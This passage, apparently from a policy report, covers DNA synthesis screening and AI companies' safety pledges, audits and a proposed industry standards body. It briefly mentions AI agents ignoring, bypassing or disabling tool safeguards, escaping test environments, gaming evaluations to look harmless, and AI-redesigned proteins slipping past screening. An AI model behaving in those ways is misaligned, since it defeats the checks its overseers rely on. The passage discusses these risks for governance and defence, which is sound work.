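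These exemptions are narrower than the top cyber tiers, where an approved tester can have the model write a working exploit. They are also harder to police. A security firm can show written permission from the owner of the network it is testing, and the network's records may show what the firm did. An AI company can check that a virologist works for a real university, but it can't see what happens in the laboratory afterwards, so it depends on the university's biosafety staff. This puts independent researchers and small start-ups at a disadvantage.

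### How gene synthesis companies check an order

Biologists can order DNA by sending the sequence as a text file to a company that makes the molecule and ships it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, describes this step as the natural place for a safeguard because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule.

The industry had an early warning in 2006, when a commercial supplier provided a buyer with a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate vetting (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). In 2009, five large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and wrote a shared set of rules, the Harmonized Screening Protocol. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, companies had started exploring screening partly to ensure that any government requirements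 would be sensible.

Under the protocol, members check the complete sequence of every gene order against a database of regulated pathogens, as ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* announced when the consortium began. Software flags suspicious similarities to known pathogens and toxins for a human to review. Members also check the person and organisation placing the order. According to SynBioBeta's *Bioeconomy Policy*, they may supply sequences from regulated pathogens or toxins only to verified government laboratories, universities and industrial laboratories that can show they do legitimate research. They must not sell synthetic genes to resellers, who could pass them to anyone. The protocol also covers keeping records, refusing orders and reporting them.

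Checking both the sequence and the customer works better than checking either alone. A vaccine laboratory may need a sequence from a dangerous virus, and a respectable customer may have a dishonest employee. AI companies combine classifiers with vetted access for the same reason. But a DNA supplier has an easier job in one respect, because it can see the whole order and take days to decide, while a chatbot's user expects an answer in seconds.

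Suppliers still disagree about which sequences are dangerous. Some harmless-looking sequences occur only in regulated pathogens, and some common organisms carry genes that resemble regulated toxins. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (Beal and Alexanian, 2025) reports that an IGSC working group tried to sort a test set of sequences into benign and potentially dangerous. Its members agreed on 76.4% of the sequences, disagreed on 5.1%, and considered the rest too poorly studied to classify.

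Beal and Alexanian lead the newer Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which is turning this approach into a standard. Each sequence gets one of three labels: flag, no flag or disputed. An inspector could then penalise a supplier for missing a sequence that everyone considers dangerous, but not for how it judges a sequence that experts dispute. AI companies could do the same with test questions. They might never agree on what counts as "significant" uplift, but they could probably agree on a large set of requests that every model should refuse and another that every model should answer.

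### What screening costs, and who stays outside

Screening makes a careful supplier slower and more expensive than a careless one. Gammack, who heads one such careful supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, while a company that skips it may win the order. Screening also makes up a larger share of an order's cost as DNA gets cheaper, a trend that IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* identifies. For example, a $5 check adds 1% to a $500 order but 10% to a $50 one.

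By a common estimate, IGSC members handle about 80% of the world's gene synthesis. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) counted 23 members and noted that a company must demonstrate its screening when it joins but never has to pass another test. Gammack calls the result "largely an honor system".

Many of the companies outside the consortium are small. Mehta and Hopkins write that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. China had no national screening guidance, yet two of its large suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, had joined the consortium and attested that they followed its rules. Foreign firms have a commercial reason to do so, because American buyers account for roughly 30–40% of purchases worldwide and US funding rules favour suppliers that screen.

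An international technical standard for screening, ISO 20688-2, has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* points out that no country is obliged to adopt it. The screening an order receives can therefore depend more on the supplier and country the customer chooses than on how dangerous the order is. Benchtop synthesisers add to the problem, because a laboratory that owns one can make DNA without placing an order.

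### Test orders that suppliers should have stopped

The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee that his team, with the FBI's approval, had tested 38 suppliers by ordering DNA fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. Thirty-six suppliers shipped the fragments, although the buyer used a pseudonym and had no ties to influenza research.

These failures were not limited to companies outside the consortium. In *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt writes that obtaining the material was surprisingly easy even from companies that check orders for hazardous sequences. The test shows that many suppliers failed to stop a customer whom the protocol was meant to stop, and that the consortium had not discovered this itself. An ordinary person might still have been unable to make the virus, since the work after delivery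 takes skill.

Screening is difficult partly because each supplier sees only its own orders. If every supplier had an 80% chance of stopping a dangerous order, a buyer who tried five of them would have a 67% chance of getting it past at least one. The buyer would be less likely to succeed if the first supplier to refuse could warn the others. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* proposes a network that would give companies legal protection when they share such information. AI companies have the same problem, since a user whom one chatbot refuses can ask another.

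### A shared flaw and a shared repair

In October 2025 a study in the journal Science found another weakness in screening software, which mostly recognises dangerous sequences by their similarity to known ones. AI tools can redesign a protein so that it looks different but may still do the same thing, and in computer tests some redesigned proteins got past the software. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* stresses that the researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and that screening companies wrote and released fixes before the paper appeared.

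Responsible disclosure, which EFF had thought a poor fit for GPT-2, suited this case because vendors could repair the flaw before publication. The repair was quick because many suppliers rely on the same few screening programs, so a few vendors could better protect many more companies. The vendors also had little reason to hide the problem, since it affected their competitors too and nobody had to admit carelessness.

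A similar software update couldn't fix the failures in Esvelt's test, because it can help a company recognise a sequence but can't make the company investigate a doubtful customer or refuse a sale. Voluntary cooperation seems to work well when all companies share a technical weakness that is cheap to repair, but much less well when the repair costs a company revenue and its rivals can avoid it.

AI companies can only partly copy the successful case. A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so a warning from one developer can help the others. But each company runs its own classifiers, so it has to build and test its own fix. Someone would also need to keep looking for new weaknesses. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes how an IGSC working group built a shared set of test sequences for this purpose, and AI developers could maintain a confidential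 set of attacks in the same way.

Some secrecy about screening is necessary. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out targets for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. One is that more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers by 2030. Another is "strategic ambiguity", which means that a criminal shouldn't be able to work out which suppliers might let an order through. This conflicts with the public's interest in knowing which companies are careless. An independent tester could ease the conflict by giving detailed results to the supplier and the government and publishing only whether the supplier passed.

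### Biological design tools and the agents that use them

Biological design tools matter here as well as chatbots. These are specialised models that predict how proteins or genomes behave or propose new ones. Anyone can download many of them, and many are made by academic groups that have nothing like a frontier developer's safety staff. A survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards, according to EIN Presswire's *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (2026). That is a campaign group's account of the survey, and many of the tools may be harmless enough not to need safeguards.

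AI has become a powerful tool for biology. Hindustan Times describes a study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, all of which infect bacteria and might help to treat disease. It also reports that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which people still had to keep running. GPT-5 tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures there and cut the cost of making a standard protein by about 40%.

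Until recently, these tools were mostly useful to experts, because a user had to choose the right one, prepare the data and interpret the output. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief dated 31 July, warns that AI agents can increasingly do this work. An agent is a general-purpose model that plans and carries out a series of tasks with other software. The Forum warns that agents may let less skilled people use advanced tools and may help experts design worse threats than they could alone.

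The combination also undermines some existing safeguards. The Forum reports that recent experiments suggest barriers built into a single tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them. An agent might also rebuild part of a restricted tool from published papers and open software. A model could pass every test as a chatbot and still supply the planning ability that makes someone else's tool dangerous.

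The Forum therefore wants developers to test agents and tools together. It suggests monitoring the agent's use of software as well as its conversation, because a suspicious sequence of actions can involve messages that each look innocent. For riskier work, it proposes access restrictions, extra authorisation, logs and human review. It also suggests giving defensive researchers access to some capabilities first. The brief calls its findings preliminary and doesn't commit members to any of these measures. The measures also wouldn't cover open-weight agents.

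This is why the Forum also points to DNA screening, which works regardless of which model produced the design. The Forum reports that upgraded software can detect some sequences that AI has reformulated or that a buyer has split into fragments. Monrad and colleagues are more worried. They write that new laboratory techniques have made gene-length screening insufficient alone, and that many current procedures may be inadequate against AI agents without further fixes. They still expect better screening to work, but say they would give it a lower priority if they stopped expecting that.

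### From a voluntary protocol to a legal duty

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking American lawmakers to make DNA screening compulsory. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed it too, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories also asked for suppliers to keep records, so that investigators could trace a threat that the initial screening had missed (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). The manufacturers' signatures are more telling because they were asking for rules on themselves, while the AI companies had nothing to lose from the regulation of another industry. The manufacturers presumably wanted the rules because they would also bind competitors that undercut them.

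The White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy covers only recipients of federal money for life sciences research, who will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

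A certified supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will test the software and the suppliers, whereas the IGSC does not test companies after they join. Under the previous framework, from 2024, suppliers attested to their own compliance.

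Buyers face the penalties. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to stop staff from using cheaper suppliers that don't screen.

The policy doesn't apply to people who spend their own money. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, an estimated 25% of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. Terrorists are also unlikely to have federal funding, so the policy protects the public from them only if suppliers choose to screen all their customers. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost.

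*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of coverage in *Science*, reports that biosecurity experts found other gaps. Esvelt objected to the 50-nucleotide minimum because a buyer could collect shorter pieces from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules for machines cover only new ones and that synthesis is not the only way to alter a pathogen. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work in time.

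Congress could extend the duty to the whole market. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and was referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither had become law by mid-November. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

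Mehta and Hopkins report that the European Union's proposed Biotech Act would require every business that sells or makes synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU to screen, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. They expect the act to be adopted in 2027. The UK has had voluntary guidance since 2024. New Zealand's bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms, which are unrelated to screening.

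## The joint pledges and whether companies kept them

AI companies have signed a series of joint pledges, each with a different group of signatories, whereas gene synthesis companies had one shared protocol. The table compares the four pledges that matter most for hacking and weapons.

| Pledge | What it asks on cyber and CBRN | How exact it is | Deadline | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
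| White House commitments, July 2023 | Test models for help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons and with hacking | Names the dangers, but not how much testing is enough | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Set thresholds for severe risks, and hold back a model if safeguards cannot keep it below them | Clear about publishing a framework; each company sets its own thresholds | February 2025 for the framework | Anyone can see whether a framework exists |
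| White House accord, September 2026 | Monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking unintentionally | Names four layers of control, but no standard for passing | None | An outside auditor, with no duty to publish the results |
| Paris call, November 2026 | Evaluate models for malicious use in cyber and all four CBRN areas | Names the dangers; the signatories have yet to write the common framework | None announced | Independent experts and a public repository of results |

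### Promises to test and promises to stop

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quotes much of the commitments' wording and scores all 16 companies against it.

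The companies promised red-teaming, in which staff or outside experts attack a model to find dangerous behaviour. They promised to give "significant attention" to whether a model could make it easier to develop, acquire or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons. They also promised to test whether it could help someone find and exploit software flaws, while noting that this ability might be useful for defence and appropriate to include in a product. Other commitments covered securing model weights, sharing information about risks, rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, and publishing reports. The stated aim was to make products safe before release, but none of the eight commitments required a company to withhold a model if its tests found something dangerous.

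It was unclear which models the commitments covered. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier". That would soon include most leading models if it meant the frontier as of July 2023, but if the benchmark rose as models improved, a company that always trailed its rivals would have no models covered. In September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best model.

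The Seoul commitments went much further. Sixteen companies signed them at a summit in May 2024, and the number later rose to 20. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the signatories promised to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, they would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". The central promises refer to severe risks in general, so each company could decide how to treat hacking or a particular weapon. The companies also promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

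### How 16 companies scored

Wang and colleagues turned the 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the phrase described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team discussed the rest. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

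The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. Averages by topic varied just as widely.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other marks of origin for AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
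| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The high score for watermarks is misleading, because half the companies made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. Without the four watermark indicators, the overall average falls to about 47%. The score for weight security is uncertain too, although it is the lowest under either figure the study gives. The abstract puts it at 17%, and the difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in one part of the study and zero in another.

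Companies did poorly on the commitments closest to weapons and hacking. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for red-teaming every listed danger. That indicator was strict, since a company that tested for weapons and hacking but not for a model's ability to copy itself would have scored zero. Even so, only seven of the 16 companies showed evidence of any internal red-teaming, and only eight of red-teaming by outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only companies with evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

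These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Wang and colleagues used no leaks, press reports or outside analyses, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company might have an excellent programme for catching dishonest employees but not disclose it, so that those employees cannot evade it. The low score for weight security therefore does not distinguish companies that broke their promise from companies that kept it without saying so.

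Companies' own claims don't reliably show whether they kept their pledges. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing beyond public disclosure. Salesforce pointed to its reward programme for reporting security flaws but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. In 2024, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories about their progress, and six replied. Wang and colleagues report that she, too, found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less evidence of information sharing and outside reporting.

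### Who published a framework after Seoul

By December 2025, 12 companies had published safety frameworks, but eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had not. A June 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues still used that count and reported that none of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai, had published a framework. The other five appear to have been IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which signed the pledge but are not among the 12 companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues graded.

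Even 12 may be too high. The count includes xAI, whose framework lacks specific capability thresholds, so it is debatable whether xAI kept the promise to define when a severe risk becomes intolerable. It also includes Cohere, which came last in Stelling and colleagues' grading.

Later counts of published frameworks will be harder to interpret as evidence that companies kept their promises. Since 1 January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. A large developer that publishes its first framework now may be doing so to comply with the law rather than to keep a pledge.

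Zhang and colleagues report that 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, made a similar pledge in December 2024, promising to assess models before releasing them. A survey by the social enterprise Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. As with the American companies, developers that published no results may still have run tests. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication but has not published the results.

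### Which promises companies keep

One explanation for this record is that companies keep promises that cost little, are visible to outsiders and match what they already do. Some of the results in Wang and colleagues' study fit this explanation. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also advertises the models. All 16 also belonged to a forum for sharing information, because they had joined a government consortium. At most two showed that they had a programme to detect insider threats, which costs more and is hard for outsiders to see.

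But companies don't always keep pledges that are cheap and visible. Paying outsiders to report flaws is fairly cheap for a large technology company and works better when publicized, yet eight of the 16 companies scored zero on it. A safety framework is also cheap to publish, at least if it promises little, and anyone can notice when it is missing, but eight of the Seoul signatories still didn't publish one.

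The evidence better supports the idea that companies keep promises that match their existing practice. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, so it already had the main document that the pledge required. The companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for those that joined in September. Both groups had more than 15 months before the study's cutoff, so the two-month head start probably explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fit the commitments better from the start. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so it is impossible to say how much the commitments changed their behavior.

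The clearest difference is between members of the Frontier Model Forum and other companies. The Forum's six members averaged 74% on the White House commitments, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. All six members had published a framework by December 2025, compared with six of the other 14 Seoul signatories. The Forum may have helped by publishing guidance and giving its members a place to discuss their practices. But its members are also among the richest and most closely watched developers, and they employ staff to write such documents, so they might have done as well without it.

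None of these scores covers the most demanding promise, made in Seoul, not to develop or deploy a model that is unacceptably risky. That promise does not depend on what competitors do, but Anthropic's February 2026 policy made its commitments to delay conditional on their actions. Anthropic could argue that it has not yet had to choose between its policy and the Seoul promise. Zhang and colleagues quote the policy director of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, who feared a "frog-boiling effect" in which companies accept slightly more risk each time.

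No outside body can decide whether Anthropic broke the Seoul pledge. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) makes a similar complaint about an earlier revision of Anthropic's policy. He judges that the voluntary commitments fail four of six tests of good governance, including accountability, because companies write the standards, judge their own performance and face no formal consequences. He offers his ratings as hypotheses for others to check, and acknowledges that frontier developers have invested more in safety than any law required.

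### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon had both joined the 2023 and Seoul pledges.

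The accord's wording, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and ensure that it does not hack systems in unintended ways
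- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the reports

The accord's list of dangers leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, although the words "areas like" allow for other dangers. More seriously, the accord sets no threshold and does not require companies to restrict any capability. They mainly promise to have working controls.

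The best argument for the accord is that controls need to change as the technology does. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, requiring effective controls and independent tests may stay useful much longer than detailed rules about how to build a model. For example, a 2023 rule about filtering a chatbot's answers might not have covered agents that break out of a test environment. Most industries with complex products already combine internal checks, outside audits and board oversight in a similar way.

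The accord also gives outsiders a public standard to cite. A shareholder, senator or customer can now ask any of the six companies who its auditor is and which directors read the reports. Congress could use the text as a starting point for legislation, because the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation. The accord also covers internal audit, which many companies' frameworks had neglected.

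The accord has no penalties, supervising agency or deadline, so a company that has not hired an auditor after a year can say that it is still looking. Mondaq notes that the accord also does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, how auditors should test, whether anyone must publish the results, or what directors should do about a serious problem. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or testing method, only a promise to meet regularly and develop standards.

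The auditor's task is also narrow, because the auditor assesses only whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company sets that intention. Suppose a company designs a filter to stop 60% of dangerous biology requests, and an auditor confirms that it does. The filter is operating as intended, but four in ten dangerous requests get through. The audit would be much more useful if the auditor also assessed whether 60% was enough.

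On balance, the critics have the stronger case. Flexibility is a good reason to leave out technical details, but it doesn't explain why the accord has no start date or public reports. Wang and colleagues had already recommended that companies publish a report on what they have done, for example six months after making a pledge. The signatories could have agreed to publish such reports and name their auditors without specifying any technical method. Outsiders can invoke the standard effectively only if they can see whether a company is meeting it.

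Some evidence from another field suggests that compulsory disclosure changes what companies do. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that after a British rule made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European ones. Emissions are much easier to measure than the quality of a safeguard, so the effect on AI companies might be smaller.

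### The Paris call and its absentees

Six weeks after the accord, on 9 November, France gathered governments and companies for a remote meeting that produced the Paris call for AI safety and security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the list of signatories from the Canadian prime minister's office. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups also signed.

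The call is more specific than the accord about what outsiders should see. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository. This could let outsiders compare companies' models directly, which is very difficult under current frameworks.

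Developers also promised to disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems, and set up ways to shut those systems down. Everyone agreed to improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents. Governments took on other duties, such as providing secure channels for whistleblowers and setting clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale damage.

Much of this is still a plan. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau said he had nothing against the content, but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. The repository could partly answer his objection, because anyone could see that an entry was missing. But the signatories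 decide which results are too sensitive to publish, and they can most easily justify withholding results on weapons and hacking.

The missing signatories weaken the call more than its wording does. The Canadian technology site BetaKit notes that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. Amazon, Nvidia and xAI did not sign either. The US Treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, according to the German agency report *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, but their countries are not among the signatories it lists. Global News counts Japan as an endorser, but this conflicts with both that report and the Canadian list. The call remains open to new signatories.

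Only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed all four pledges. Mistral AI signed the Paris call although it was apparently among the companies that had not published the framework they promised in Seoul. It did not have to keep that promise before signing the call.

### What the signatories have done since September

OpenAI and Anthropic have taken several steps that fit the accord, but most of them have other explanations. OpenAI's new safety reviews and safety cases followed the Hugging Face attack, and its board committee for overseeing safety decisions already existed. Earlier in September, before anyone signed the accord, Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. There is little sign that the accord caused these practices, though it may make them harder to abandon.

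The companies also have a likely place to carry out their promise to meet and develop standards, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a joint standards body in September. Keeping that promise is easier than submitting to an audit, since companies can hold many meetings without agreeing on a standard.

Meta and xAI would be a better test of whether the accord changes behaviour. Their 2025 frameworks scored far lower on governance than Anthropic's, so they had more to add. If either company names a credible auditor and publishes the findings, that would be good evidence that a joint pledge can change a company's practice. The accord sets no deadline for either company to do this.

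## A shared standards body for AI companies

The joint pledges left each company to decide what counts as a severe risk or a working control. A shared standards body could write one set of definitions and check whether companies meet them. AI companies have had a weak version of such a body since 2023, and three of them now want a stronger one.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It is a non-profit funded by its members' fees. Only companies that build frontier models can join, so universities, customers and campaign groups have no vote.

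Specialists from the Forum's member companies work together on subjects such as biological risk, cyber risk and safety frameworks. Their reports and briefs give the companies a common vocabulary for thresholds. The Forum also helped set up the AI Safety Fund to pay for outside research. The fund started with more than $10 million from the Forum's four founders and several philanthropists.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to make it easier to share sensitive information. The agreement covers flaws in models and safeguards, such as a new jailbreak; threats, such as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Outsiders can't see how often members share information under it.

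The Forum has no power over a member that ignores its advice. It doesn't inspect members' systems or fine them, and it can't delay a release. Membership demands so little that Meta could stay in the Forum while opposing industry-wide coordination on safety standards. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected calls for such coordination and wanted each company to take responsibility for its own products. A few days later, Zuckerberg signed the White House accord, whose signatories promised to meet and develop standards.

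### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a much stronger body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms under government supervision. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Most of the money would probably come from industry, because the body would need highly paid staff and a lot of computing power.

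The body would choose benchmarks and set the score above which a model counts as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The rule could apply to foreign and open-weight models too. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

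The tests would cover hacking, biology and other dangerous abilities, as well as attempts by AI agents to deceive people or get around their safeguards. Hassabis suggested updating the tests about every three months. Developers would help write them at first, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret. Secrecy matters because a company that knows the questions can train its model to do well on them, or to look harmless, without changing how it behaves outside the tests.

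Hassabis would exempt all models that fall outside the definition of a frontier model, including those from start-ups and universities. This leaves a gap, because a specialised tool for designing proteins could score poorly on general benchmarks and still help someone make a pathogen. General benchmarks are better at identifying models with the widest range of dangerous capabilities.

The proposal also offers a questionable reward. Hassabis expects the "Frontier Lab" title to carry significant prestige, but a company would earn it by building a powerful model. The company would be encouraged to adopt good safety practices but could hold the title without them. It would be better to award the title only to companies that pass the review.

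Even a 30-day review would shrink a company's lead if its rivals could avoid it. If every company had to wait, the lead would stay the same, so careful companies have good reason to want the review made compulsory.

Several rivals welcomed the idea, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, according to Peers in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei broadly agreed that outsiders should test frontier models before release, and that an American-led body should set standards, certify compliance and be able to limit access to dangerous systems. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reported that Hassabis had also talked to the White House and European officials and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year.

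### How a federal plan became a private one

For a few weeks, the US government seemed likely to take part. Axios reported that officials privately considered a completely hands-off approach untenable because fears about hacking had already led them to improvise regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In July, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished by Claims Journal, reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with help from industry.

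The White House drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled. Unnamed people gave explanations to The Information, a technology news site, and accounts of its story emphasise different causes. In a Chinese account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 blames public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the draft lacked enough support inside the administration. Both could be true, since the two executives' opposition might have made officials less willing to back the order. 李 adds that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more.

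OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, as Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. The body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It has no connection with the similarly named Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London.

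By early December 2026 there were no reports that SAFA had launched. The reported details of its name, timetable, functions and possible leaders all come from The Information's unnamed sources, and Stan notes that her publication had not independently verified them. OpenAI's public statement is good evidence that the three companies were trying to create such a body, but not that they had agreed on the details. In late November Altman still hoped that the field could agree on common limits to AI development, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*.

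### What SAFA would do

According to 李's account, SAFA would have four main functions:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model is deployed
- writing rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

The White House accord requires an outside auditor but sets no qualifications, so SAFA could decide who is competent to audit. Common rules for reporting incidents could also make companies' reports comparable. At present, one company might disclose every time an agent leaves its test environment, while another discloses only the escapes that cause damage. The second company would look safer even if its agents escaped more often.

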